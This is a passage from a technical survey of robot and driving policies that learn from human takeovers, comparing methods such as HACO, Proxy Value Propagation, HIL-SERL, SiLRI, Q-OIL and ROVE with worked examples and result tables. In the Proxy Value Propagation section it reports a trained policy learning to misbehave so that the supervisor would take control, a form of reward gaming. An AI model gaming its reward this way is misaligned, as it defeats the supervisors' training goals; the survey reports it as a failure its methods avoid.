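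Despite these training figures, the trained policy averaged 0.79 crashes per test drive, compared with 0.16 for the human driver. It also drove timidly and often gave way at intersections, which Li and colleagues attribute to supervisors slowing the car down when they took over. In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO succeeded on 35% of drives in an unfamiliar town after 8,000 training steps. A conventional learner needed 500,000 steps to match that.

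The success rate in MetaDrive also depended on how people supervised, falling from 83% to 40% when they took over less often but for longer. This result contrasts with the second section's advice for real robots, which was to let the learner fail repeatedly before helping.

### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplify the idea. HACO only pushes the values of the two actions apart, so nothing fixes their level. Proxy Value Propagation gives both a definite target:

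label loss = (Q(supervisor's action) − 1)² + (Q(learner's action) + 1)²

If the critic gives the supervisor's action a value of 0.2 and the learner's action a value of 0.4, the loss is 0.64 + 1.96 = 2.6. The critic also trains on every recorded step with the reward-free backward update.

The +1 and −1 can't both be used as rewards. Computing the critic's target for a step requires the state that followed, and that state is unknown for the learner's overridden action because the car never executed it. Only the +1 for the supervisor's action can serve as a reward. When Peng, Mo and colleagues tried this, the policy learned to misbehave so that the supervisor would take control. A value label avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the next state.

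Proxy Value Propagation spreads its labels backward differently from RLIF. At step 61 of the running episode, steering left has the label +1 and steering right has −1. The value of step 60 depends on which of these the learner would currently choose at step 61. Early in training it still steers right, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the value of step 60 moves towards −0.95 and that of step 46 towards −0.46. Once the learner has picked up the correction, the same values move towards +0.95 and +0.46. The critic then no longer assigns the drift a low value, because a good recovery follows it. RLIF keeps the penalty at step 60 however well the learner can recover. This contrast follows from the two update rules, not from an experiment. In practice, takeovers became rarer as learners trained with Proxy Value Propagation improved.

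In MetaDrive, Peng, Mo and colleagues had people supervise with a keyboard. Proxy Value Propagation reached its best result after about 40,000 steps, 14,600 of them under human control. Set beside the earlier tests by Li and colleagues, the success rates show how much such comparisons can vary:

| Method | Li and colleagues (steering wheel) | Peng, Mo and colleagues (keyboard) |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 4.5% |
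| Intervention Weighted Regression | 64% | 46.5% |
| HACO | 83% | 13.9% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | – | 85.7% |

HACO scored 83% in one study and 14% in the other, although both used the same simulator and the research teams overlapped. The control device may be one reason, since a keyboard key is either up or down while a steering wheel turns smoothly. Different supervisors and the small number of runs may also have contributed. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, Proxy Value Propagation reached only 46%, with a quarter of the training steps. A single figure from one study is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform with other people.

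Results within one study are more informative. Proxy Value Propagation's success rate fell from 86% to 22% without the backward update, so the labels alone were not enough. Adding the simulator's own reward to the full method lowered the rate from 86% to 76%. Peng, Mo and colleagues suggest that this reward may not match what people want.

In CARLA, the method succeeded on 73% of drives, compared with 60% for Intervention Weighted Regression and 40% for HACO. Its success rate fell to 33% if training ignored the learner's own steps, or if it sampled all steps in proportion to their number instead of drawing equally from takeovers and other steps. Without equal sampling, the car sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start, because that part of a demonstration lasts only a moment. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the method learned to drive in 16 minutes with 1,200 human steps.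 It also solved a grid puzzle in which the agent picks each move from a fixed list, while a standard reinforcement learner failed.

The researchers asked supervisors to rate, on a scale up to 5, how well the learner followed their intentions, how well it performed, and how little stress the training caused. Proxy Value Propagation scored 4.8, 4.8 and 4.7, while HACO scored 3.0, 3.3 and 2.3. Intervention Weighted Regression scored 4.5 on stress, and its gap from Proxy Value Propagation was well within the spread of answers.

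HACO's poor stress score probably reflects its entropy term, which encourages random actions. Such exploration can help a policy that learns without a supervisor, but it can exhaust a person who has to watch. It makes the car jitter, and supervisors reported that they struggled to respond when the car suddenly swerved. Proxy Value Propagation uses a policy with no randomness. When the researchers added some, success in CARLA fell to 20% and the supervisor had to control nearly twice as many steps.

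### Physical robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted the method for real machines and called it PVP4Real. The critic keeps the same labels and backward update. The policy now also copies the supervisor's actions directly, which keeps it closer to human behaviour while the critic is still unreliable:

policy loss = −Q(learner's action) − ln π(supervisor's action)

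The second term applies only to takeover steps, and π is the learner's policy. The robots trained from scratch, without demonstrations or a task reward. In one task, the robot had to use colour and depth images to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front of it. In the other, it had to follow a person at a distance and stop when they stopped. A separate program found the person in the image.

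The team used a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, and reported that training took at most 15 minutes. The software chose an action every 0.2 seconds, so training took no more than 4,500 steps. This suggests that takeovers alone can quickly train a simple behaviour on a real machine. Neither task involved planning a route or dealing with fast traffic.

The team compared the methods in MetaDrive over eight runs each, with a simulated supervisor. PVP4Real completed more drives than HACO and Expert Intervention Learning, and it needed less help than either of them or Proxy Value Propagation. The simulated supervisor took over whenever it would have been unlikely to choose the learner's action itself. Real people don't seem to react to single actions like this, so the ranking might change with human supervisors.

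### Letting software choose the moment

All these methods need someone to watch constantly and take over at the right time. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train a second policy, the gating agent, to decide when to call the supervisor. It estimates the long-term value of leaving the learner in control and of calling the supervisor, and picks the option with the higher value.

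After a call, the supervisor does three things:

1. They say whether the situation needed a takeover.
2. They drive for a fixed number of steps.
3. They say whether this takeover went better than the previous one.

The answers become the gating agent's reward. For the comparisons, the software fits a reward model in which the takeover with the higher total reward is more likely to be preferred. Xue and colleagues argue that people compare two attempts more reliably than they drive or judge danger in real time.

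The learner gets −1 on the step before each handover and 0 otherwise, as in RLIF. Unlike RLIF, the method never trains the learner on the supervisor's steps. In the running episode, the learner would treat step 60 as the end of one drive and step 81 as the start of another. Leaving out the supervisor's steps keeps clumsy corrections out of the training data, but it also removes the only examples of how to recover.

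Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on the performance of the learner and supervisor together during training:

return of the pair ≥ better of the two returns − 2ε/(1 − γ)²

In this formula, ε is the largest error in the learned reward model. With γ = 0.99, the maximum loss in return is 20 for an error of 0.001 per step and 200 for an error of 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the second bound is too loose to be informative. The bound is useful only if the reward model is very accurate.

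Xue and colleagues report that, in simulated walking and driving, their method made training safer, produced better policies and gave supervisors a better experience than earlier methods did. They tested it with both simulated supervisors and people new to the tasks. On a real road, though, if the gating agent missed a danger, a half-trained policy would be driving the car with nobody watching. A safety driver would still have to pay attention, at least until the gating agent had proved reliable.

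### Whether people time takeovers as RLIF assumes

When Teegavarapu and colleagues compared methods with four human supervisors, two reinforcement learning methods, apparently including RLIF, failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. The small number of steps probably doesn't fully explain the failure. In the peg task, Luo and colleagues' robot took ten actions per second and trained for 20 minutes, which is at most 12,000 steps.

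The timing assumption may be part of the reason. RLIF's simulated supervisor took over after about 95% of clearly inferior actions and 5% of others. The link was much weaker in the recordings of real people, who, the figures given earlier imply, intervened on about 11% of the steps that a rule for single bad actions flagged and on roughly 6.5% of the others.

The penalty still falls more often on bad actions than on good ones, so training on it still favors good actions on average. But by a rough statistical estimate, telling those two rates apart takes hundreds of times as many steps as telling 5% from 95%.

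A second problem is that people seem to respond to progress over several steps, so the same action in the same state may be penalized after a stall but not after steady progress. For a critic that receives only the current state, this difference is noise. Luo and colleagues' tests with random takeovers show that uninformative timing can do a lot of damage, at least when the corrections are also poor.

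The idea that RLIF failed because of real people's timing is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. Takeovers that follow lost progress still follow bad stretches of behaviour, and the critic can carry a late penalty back to the actions that caused it. RLIF also learned two tasks from a real operator, who presumably did not follow the formula either. The comparison by Teegavarapu and colleagues changed more than timing, because their method also receives a reward for success and copies the corrections. Training RLIF with the same corrections under both timing rules, one based on single bad actions and the other on lost progress, would test this explanation more directly.

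## Reinforcement learning with a task reward and takeovers

Takeovers show which behaviour the supervisor rejects, but not whether the learner has completed the task. A task reward adds that information. Suppose the running episode has a reward of 1 at step 100, when the car reaches the end of the stretch, and 0 at every other step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the supervisor's first corrective action, at step 61, has a value of 0.95^39, or about 0.14. If a smoother recovery brought the car to the end ten steps sooner, its first action would have a value of about 0.23. A policy that copies corrections reproduces the supervisor's recovery, but one that maximises the reward will switch to the smoother recovery once it has tried it, and can therefore surpass the supervisor.

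A robot that moves at random may never insert a plug into a socket, and then its critic has no reward to learn from. Demonstrations and takeovers provide early successes and bring the robot close to the goal.

Someone also has to define success in a form that software can check. The experiments below all involve robots handling objects, where a camera can usually show whether the job is done, but there is no equally simple check for good driving.

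### HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, which most later methods in this section build on or use as a baseline. It trains a separate policy for each task:

1. The operator steers the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then judges from camera images whether the task is complete.
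2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The policy controls the robot, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.
4. The software stores corrections in both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for new experience. It stores the learner's own steps only in the second.
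5. A separate process draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the critic and the policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

Storing the corrections twice gives them extra weight. Suppose the car's training starts with 20 demonstrations of 100 steps and continues with 100 episodes like the running example. The demonstration buffer then holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 2,000 corrections, and the second buffer holds 8,000 learner steps and the same 2,000 corrections. The average batch is 40% learner steps, 35% corrections and 25% demonstrations, although corrections are only a sixth of the steps recorded.

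The updates come from RLPD, the off-policy algorithm that RLIF also uses. The critic learns from the same backward update, with the success reward in place of the takeover penalty. The policy minimises:

policy loss = −Q(s, learner's action) − α × entropy

The weight α adjusts automatically during training. A correction affects the policy only through the critic, which raises the value of the supervisor's action if it leads to success. Neither update trains the policy to copy the supervisor. A clumsy correction takes longer to succeed, so its value is lower, and the policy can learn a better action instead.

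Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to help often at first and less as the policy improves. They found that learning was faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They also warn against repeated long takeovers that carry the task through to success, because these make the critic overestimate values and can destabilise training. Presumably the critic learns high values for early states from successes that only the operator could have produced.

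The classifier is another source of error. Its accuracy was generally above 95%, but a 5% error rate would still produce about five wrong labels in a 100-step episode, and any false success rewards a failed attempt. Zhao, Jin and colleagues found that such errors persisted in live training, so their operators corrected the labels with a foot pedal and the software retrained the classifier as training continued.

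The table compares HIL-SERL with cloned policies trained on the same amount of human data. The times are for completing the task once.

| Task | Training | HIL-SERL | Cloning | HIL-SERL time | Cloning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 100% | 29% | 4.8 s | 8.3 s |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 h | 100% | 79% | 3.3 s | 6.7 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 100% | 26% | 6.7 s | 13.4 s |
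| Clip a cable | 1.25 h | 100% | 95% | 4.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 100% | 77% | 2.7 s | 6.5 s |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 100% | 79% | 2.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | 100% | 35% | 2.4 s | 8.9 s |
| Whole shelf | – | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |

The clearest benefit of the reward is speed. Cloning nearly solved the cable-clipping task, but HIL-SERL took only about 60% as long to complete it. Luo, Xu and colleagues report that their policies were also faster than people on almost all tasks.

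Other tasks included using two arms to fit a timing belt, flipping an object in a pan, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. For Jenga, the team used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers, because correcting the robot during the strike would have been impractical.

Other research teams obtained weaker results from HIL-SERL. It was one of two methods that failed to learn in Teegavarapu and colleagues' short, human-supervised training runs. When Zhao, Jin and colleagues trained it to hang a decorative knot on a hook, it failed all 15 test trials. They moved objects by up to 30 centimetres in each direction, compared with less than ten in earlier work, and let the robot rotate its gripper freely, which gave it far more to explore. These teams were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods, but the results suggest that its perfect scores depend on a small workspace and enough training time.

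### Copying closely where supervisors are consistent

HIL-SERL doesn't force the policy to copy a bad correction, but the policy is slow to benefit from a good one because the critic must first learn the action's value. Copying corrections is faster, but the policy also learns the supervisor's clumsiness. Several newer methods are designed as a compromise between the two approaches.

SiLRI, the algorithm of Zhao, Jin and colleagues, varies the amount of copying from state to state. The team noticed that operators moved in much the same way every time when they picked up the knot, but varied a lot where the task demanded precision. SiLRI treats this variation as a sign that the operator is unsure. It trains a network on the demonstrations and corrections to predict the supervisor's average action b(s) and its spread σ(s), and maximises the task reward subject to a constraint:

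distance between the learner's action and b(s) ≤ κ × σ(s)

The constant κ sets how tight the constraint is. A weight λ(s), which another network sets for each state, enforces it:

policy loss = [−Q(s, a) + λ(s) × (a − b(s))²] / (λ(s) + 1)

The weight λ rises while the squared distance exceeds κ × σ(s) + 0.1 and otherwise falls towards zero. The policy learns only from the critic at λ = 0, while copying has 80% of the total weight at λ = 4.

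For the car, let steering run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), with κ = 1. Suppose that at the edge of the road, past corrections average −0.4 with a spread of 0.05, which gives an allowance of 0.15. If the learner steers 0.1, the squared distance is 0.25. This exceeds the allowance, so λ rises and pulls the policy towards the supervisor's action. Later in the correction, when the car is almost back in the middle of its lane, past corrections might have a spread of 0.3. The allowance is then 0.4, so the same squared distance falls within it and the critic guides the policy instead.

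The weakness of this rule is that consistent actions aren't always good ones. If a safety driver always slams on the brakes, their actions have a small spread, so SiLRI would copy the habit closely until the driver's behaviour changed. Conversely, skilled operators' actions can vary because two ways of grasping an object are equally good.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested the trained policies on four of their eight tasks, with 15 trials each. In a second set of trials, they moved the object while the robot was reaching for or pushing it. The table gives the total successes across the four tasks. ConRFT also combines a critic with copying, but it gives copying a small, fixed weight.

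| Method | Undisturbed, of 60 | Disturbed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 43 | 13 |
| HIL-SERL | 25 | 12 |
| ConRFT | 35 | 20 |
| SiLRI | 53 | 41 |

HG-DAgger came second when nothing moved but lost most of its successes when something did. On the bin-closing task, it fell from 14 successes to 1, while SiLRI fell from 15 to 14. Copying had apparently taught it only a narrow set of movements. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the training time HIL-SERL needed. It closed the bin and inserted a USB plug faster than the human operators.

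When the team removed the critic from SiLRI on the bin task, performance dropped sharply. Without copying, the policy reached a similar level to full SiLRI, but about 13 minutes later. With a fixed copying weight of 0.5, the policy learned quickly and then got worse as more imperfect corrections came in.

### Treating a correction as a preference

A supervisor's action may be better than the learner's without being worth copying exactly. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use this weaker information together with a task reward. As in Predictive Preference Learning, the software stores both the supervisor's action and the one it overrode. Alongside the usual reinforcement learning losses, the policy then trains on a preference loss:

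preference loss = w(s) × (distance to supervisor's action − distance to overridden action)

The loss falls when the policy moves towards the supervisor's action or away from the one the supervisor overrode. A network sets the strength w(s) for each state. On takeover steps, it trains towards this target:

target for w(s) = σ(Q(supervisor's action) − Q(learner's current action))

Here σ is the function from Predictive Preference Learning with values between 0 and 1, not the spread in SiLRI. The target is 0 on the learner's own steps, so the preference has little effect far from any takeover.

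The target depends on what the learner would do now, not on what it did at the time of the takeover. As the learner improves, the difference in value shrinks and the preference should weaken. But the target is still 0.5 when the difference reaches zero, because σ(0) = 0.5. With a success reward of 1, values lie roughly between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. Some preference therefore remains on takeover steps even when the critic assigns a higher value to the learner's action.

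Mo and colleagues tested the policies on a real robot arm, without help:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Modified Proxy Value Propagation | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues do not report the number of trials. Every success rate is an even percentage, which is consistent with 50 trials. If there were 50, OHP-RL and SiLRI differed by one success on the sandbag task. OHP-RL's clearest advantage is on the ball task. HACO, which learns without a task reward, almost never succeeded, but its results have varied widely between studies, so this is limited evidence that takeovers alone can't teach such tasks.

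The most useful result for driving came from changing how people corrected the robot. In the main sandbag test, they moved it close to the path it should follow. When they only moved it away from danger, without helping it towards the goal, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A car's supervisor often corrects in a similar way, since their first concern is to get the car away from the edge. A method that copies this correction learns less about completing the drive than one that only treats it as an improvement.

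The bell task also shows that a task reward can leave out safety. The robot had to press the bell from above, because contact from the side could tip it over. Without preferences, the policy tended to rush to make contact and slide sideways near the bell. With preferences, w(s) was highest close to the bell, where this mistake was most likely. This result comes from one trained network on one task, but it suggests that takeovers can mark a dangerous region even when the reward does not.

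On the bell task, the full method reached 100% success, compared with 76% using a fixed strength of 0.5 and 34% using preferences without reinforcement learning.

### A bonus for the supervisor's actions

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed the Q-OIL algorithm after studying how people take over. It adds a small bonus to the reward whenever the supervisor is in control, which encourages the learner to explore what the supervisor did without having to match it exactly. The obvious implementation, which uses a single critic, overvalues mistakes.

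Take the running episode with a success reward of 1 at step 100 and a bonus of 0.1 on each of the 20 corrected steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bonuses add this much to the value of step 60, the last before the takeover:

0.1 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰) ≈ 1.22

This is more than the success reward of 1, which is worth only 0.13 at step 60 because it arrives 40 steps later. Steering towards the edge now appears to be one of the car's best actions.

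The critic's target uses the action the learner would choose next, so the full 1.22 reaches step 60 only if the learner has already learned to make the corrections. The problem therefore grows as the learner gets better at recovering.

Q-OIL uses two critics to prevent this. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic also receives the bonus, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

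task target = task reward + γ × task critic's value of the next step

optimistic target = task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value of the next step

The policy maximises the optimistic critic's value. Since the task critic never receives a bonus, no bonus can propagate to earlier steps. The table shows the values for the case where the learner would follow the recorded path.

| Step | Task critic | One critic with bonus | Optimistic critic |
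|---|---|---|---|
| 50, bad steering begins | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 60, last before the takeover | 0.13 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| 61, first correction | 0.14 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| 80, last correction | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 81, learner drives again | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If steering straight at step 50 would also have brought the car to the end at step 100, with no takeover, that action would have a value of 0.08 in every column. A single critic would give the drift about ten times that value, while the optimistic critic would give both actions the same value.

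The second critic, however, only removes false credit for the drift; it doesn't penalize it. If the learner can recover as well as the supervisor did, and the detour takes no extra time, the task reward doesn't discourage it from approaching the edge. If the learner can't recover, the task critic lowers the value of step 60 only once it has learned how badly continuing to drift would end, and the supervisor rarely lets the drift go that far.

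The bonus can also slow the learner's improvement beyond its supervisor's level. At step 61, a recovery that finished five steps sooner would be worth only about 0.04 more, which is less than the bonus of 0.1. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself because takeovers make up less of the data as the learner improves. This is true of the buffer as a whole, but in states where only the supervisor has driven, every recorded action still carries the bonus.

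The policy also learns to copy corrections, with a small weight of about 0.1. In simulation, results were stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew. In a simple navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid, the single-critic learner got stuck before reaching the goal.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 training runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer takeovers than the baselines. One person supervised three real tasks, on which Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the baselines', with almost 30% less human effort. These real tests used only 10 or 20 trials per policy.

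The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controls two robot arms. They left the model unchanged and trained a small policy to adjust its actions. The baseline combined reinforcement learning with copying, which is equivalent to Q-OIL with a bonus of zero.

| Task | Method | Full task completed | Steps under human control in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bag's side pocket | Q-OIL | 15 of 30 | 18.1% |
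| | Baseline | 0 of 30 | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 7 of 10 | 10.7% |
| | Baseline | 3 of 10 | 23.8% |

Chance in the test trials can't plausibly explain the difference on the bottle task, although another training run might have turned out differently. The coffee result is much weaker evidence because it comes from only ten trials.

### Grading the corrections by their outcome

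*ROVE* uses a critic to select which parts of a takeover to imitate. This suits humanoid robots, whose operators often fumble at first. The critic estimates the value V(s) of a state rather than of an action, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task, which contain no robot actions.

The rewards are those described earlier: −1 per step, and −500 for a failure that leads to a takeover. For each state, the target is the sum of the next 16 rewards plus the value of the state that follows them. The critic minimises a lopsided squared error:

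critic loss = weight × (target − V(s))²

The weight is τ if the target is above the current estimate and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5, the critic learns the average outcome. A higher τ moves its estimate toward the better outcomes. Suppose half the recorded attempts from some state recover, with a total reward of −40, and half fail, with −540. The average is −290, but with τ = 0.9 the critic's estimate is −90. This approximates what a good recovery could achieve, using only outcomes that have occurred. If those recoveries were lucky, the estimate will be too high.

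The software then calculates an advantage for each stretch of 16 steps:

advantage = rewards over the 16 steps + V(state after them) − V(state before them)

It labels the best 30% of stretches as positive and the rest as negative, and trains the robot's model to reproduce every action given its label. In use, the model predicts an action under each label and shifts its output from the negative prediction towards the positive one. Gu and colleagues' labels, described earlier, also let a model learn from mixed data, but they record who acted rather than how well the stretch went.

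If the supervisor in the running episode fumbles until step 65, the −500 falls at step 65, and every 16-step stretch that starts between steps 50 and 65 includes it. If other drives from the same position as step 50 went well, the optimistic critic keeps that state's value high, so the drift has a strongly negative advantage. Unlike the bonus in Q-OIL, this method gives negative labels to both the error that led to the takeover and the fumbling, while the later recovery can still receive a positive label.

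Over three rounds of takeovers and training, successes rose from 9 to 16 in 20 trials of erasing a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 in 30 trials of putting bread in a toaster. *ROVE* also had the best average result among methods trained on the same kind of data. The evidence for the optimistic loss itself is weaker, because the researchers compared it with ordinary averaging mainly by plotting the values for a recorded episode.

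The methods differ as follows when they train on the running episode:

| Method | Corrections, steps 61–80 | Bad steering, steps 50–60 |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | data for the critic | valued by what follows |
| SiLRI | copied closely where supervisors are consistent | valued by what follows |
| OHP-RL | preferred to the overridden actions | valued by what follows |
| Q-OIL | bonus and light copying | valued by what follows, without the bonus |
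| ROVE | copied under a positive or negative label | lowered by the failure penalty |

None of these papers compares all the methods, so their success rates can't show which is best. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which shapes the critic's values around the supervisor's actions, compares its method with HIL-SERL, SiLRI and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, but not with the other three methods.

### Large pretrained robot models

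*ROVE* takes its labelling scheme from RECAP, the training method that the company Physical Intelligence presented in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025). RECAP begins with demonstrations of many tasks and trains a value function alongside a large vision-language-action model. The model receives a yes-or-no label showing whether an action's advantage exceeds a threshold, which lets it learn from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections together. The paper warns that exaggerating the difference between the two labels too much when running the model can push the robot's movements to extremes and make them aggressive.

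In RECAP, takeovers supply recoveries from the model's own mistakes and count as good examples. *ROVE* questions whether they should count as good examples. It compared its method with its own version of RECAP, which gave every human action after the initial fumbling a positive label. *ROVE*'s method graded those actions too, and it had the higher average success rate. Its critic also used a different loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

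Training on a fleet of robots gives a shared model more experience. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. It trained a single model on the robots' autonomous attempts and the human takeovers, then returned the model to the robots for further work. The critic estimated a range of possible outcomes for each situation instead of a single average, because rewards were rare and the data came from many sources. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, with the largest gains on the long tasks.

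That figure does not measure the value of takeovers, because the model also learned from the robots' own successes and failures. *Learning from Fleet Experience* gives a reason for caution, since it studied learning with up to 96 robots and no additional expert supervision of their actions. It kept each robot's collection time fixed and increased the number of robots, so more experience came from the fleet rather than from people. Large fleets may therefore be able to replace some human correction with practice, at least on tasks where failures have minor consequences.

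Gu and colleagues train their model during deployment without a critic. They compared it with a model that stayed fixed while people supervised it for the same length of time and was trained afterwards. In 20 test attempts per task, the two models tied at inserting screwdriver bits. The continuously updated model succeeded one more time on each of the two towel tasks and two more times at packing a chain. Updating during the session made improvements available sooner but had little effect on the final result.

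Their tests do not isolate the effect of the takeovers either. None of the reduced versions described earlier kept the learner's actions while leaving out the corrections. The comparison with extra demonstrations replaced the whole session, including the robot's own actions.

A direct test would give two copies of a model the same robot time and the same amount of human data, with takeovers for one and ordinary demonstrations for the other. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, come closer to this in a simulation of window installation with two millimetres of clearance on each side. They test the effect of takeovers separately from the effects of planning several actions at once and preparing the critic before online training, and conclude that all three contribute in complementary ways. But their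 policy learned a single task in simulation, so the results do not establish how much takeovers add to a large pretrained model on real robots.

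## How many takeovers are needed

There is no standard number of takeovers, and most papers don't count them. They instead report steps under human control, minutes of training, or demonstrations recorded beforehand. These measures can give different impressions of the same training run.

### Measuring the effort

The running episode gives the following figures:

| Measure | Running episode |
|---|---|
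| Takeovers | 1 |
| Steps under the supervisor's control | 20 |
| Intervention fraction | 20% |
| Time spent correcting | 2 seconds |
| Time spent watching | 10 seconds |
| Demonstrations recorded beforehand | counted separately |

The number of takeovers and the intervention fraction can fall by different amounts, as they did in an experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues. While their large pretrained model learned to put a bottle in a bag's pocket, the supervisor took over 36 times with the baseline method and 17 times with Q-OIL, a fall of 53%. The intervention fraction fell by only 28%. The two runs had similar training budgets, so takeovers with Q-OIL must have lasted about one and a half times as long on average.

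Averaging the fraction across episodes can distort it too. Suppose a supervisor controls all of one 20-step episode and none of four 200-step episodes. The average of the five fractions is 20%, but the supervisor controlled 20 of 820 steps, or 2.4%. Yin and colleagues avoid this by adding up the steps of the last five episodes before dividing. They use the measure to test WHIRL, their method for robot hands, which predicts takeovers and trains the policy to avoid states where one is likely.

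Their measure describes the end of training, when the policy needs the least help. On a drawer-opening task, WHIRL's final fraction was 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for a version without the predictive model. The paper presents this as an 84% reduction in the operator's burden. But an episode lasts at most 450 steps, at 20 steps per second, so five episodes contain at most 2,250 steps, and the difference is at most about 214 steps, or 11 seconds of human control. The saving over all of training could be larger or smaller than 84%.

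Step counts also leave out the time between episodes. At 20 steps per second, the 8,000 training steps on the drawer task take less than seven minutes, but Yin and colleagues say that each combination of task and method took hours of robot time.

### What the studies report

The table gives one result per method, with an extra row for Q-OIL on a large pretrained model. Dashes mark missing totals. The minutes for simulated driving assume ten steps per second, which matches HACO's 30,000 steps in about 50 minutes.

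| Method | Task | Prior demonstrations | Human control | Total interaction | Result without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Driving around parked cars | 10,000 steps | just under 10,000 steps | – | no collisions on 5 layouts |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Small car, sharp turn | 1 drive | 311 steps (about 1 min) | 1,120 steps | no collisions |
| HACO | Simulated driving | none | 8,300 steps (14 min) | 30,000 steps (50 min) | 83% |
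| Proxy Value Propagation | Simulated driving | none | 14,600 steps (24 min) | 40,000 steps (67 min) | 86% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Simulated driving | none | 2,900 steps (5 min) | 10,000 steps (17 min) | 76% |
| RLIF | Inserting a peg | 5 | – | 20 min | 20 of 20 |
| HIL-SERL | Inserting a memory card | 20–30 | – | 1.5 h | 100% |
| Q-OIL, one arm | Pen, shirt button and peg | 10–20 | – | up to 10,000 steps | 10–50 points above baselines |
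| Q-OIL, large pretrained model | Bottle into a bag's pocket | 25 | 17 takeovers, 18.1% of steps | – | 15 of 30 |
| WHIRL | Opening a drawer | 15–30 | 1.8% of steps at the end | about 8,000 steps | 19 of 20 |

Only one row has a count of takeovers. The 8,300 human steps for HACO could be 100 long takeovers or 1,000 short ones.

In the four rows with both figures in steps, the supervisor watched 2.7 to 3.6 times as long as they steered. The ratio can be much higher when the policy starts out competent, as in Gu and colleagues' session with screwdriver bits, where it was 27 to 1. Most of the effort in that session was watching, which counts of corrections don't include.

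The demonstrations column also leaves out the recordings for HIL-SERL's success classifier. The 25 demonstrations for the large pretrained model don't include its pretraining data.

These rows can't reliably rank the methods, because handling a drawer and driving on a busy road are different tasks and the studies stopped training at different points. The figures for Expert Intervention Learning cover training until the car stopped colliding, those for WHIRL until its measurements levelled off, and those for Predictive Preference Learning up to a fixed budget.

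The same method can need very different amounts of help on the same task. *UniIntervene* (2026) and *UniIntervene++* describe two systems from Nanyang Technological University that automate part of the supervisor's job. Both papers use HIL-SERL as a baseline, with the same type of robot arm and the same kind of operator controller. In both, HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard with 85% success, but the operator controlled 30.5% of the training steps in one paper and 63.1% in the other. UniIntervene needed human control on 10.9% of steps in both papers, so it reduced human control by either 64% or 83%, depending on which baseline we use.

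### What the theory counts

The guarantees from the first section count labels and rounds of training. They have no term for takeovers or for time spent watching.

The two bounds give a rough idea of how many labels each method needs. Suppose an episode has T = 100 steps, one mistake adds at most u = 5 to the future cost, and we can accept a total extra cost of 1. The cloning bound is T²ε, so the error rate ε must be at most 1 in 10,000. The DAgger bound is uTε, so ε must be at most 1 in 500. If the error rate falls in proportion to the number of labels, cloning needs 20 times as many labels as DAgger. For an episode of 200 steps, it needs 40 times as many. Spencer and colleagues describe the same pattern in the amount of data each method needs.

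DAgger's expert would label all 100 steps of the running episode, but the supervisor supplied actions for only 20. The bound doesn't show whether those 20 would have been enough.

Foster and colleagues found that interaction can't improve on cloning under certain conditions. Their comparison counts whole episodes, so their result doesn't settle whether a learner that asks for help only at well-chosen steps could need fewer labels.

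Well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to learn when a supervisor would take over. Suppose a supervisor always takes over when the car is more than a certain distance from the middle of its lane, and we know only that this distance is between 0 and 1.6 metres. We could ask whether they would take over at 0.8 metres, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. Five answers narrow the boundary down to a 5-centimetre range. If the positions were random instead, we would need about 63 answers on average to find the boundary as precisely.

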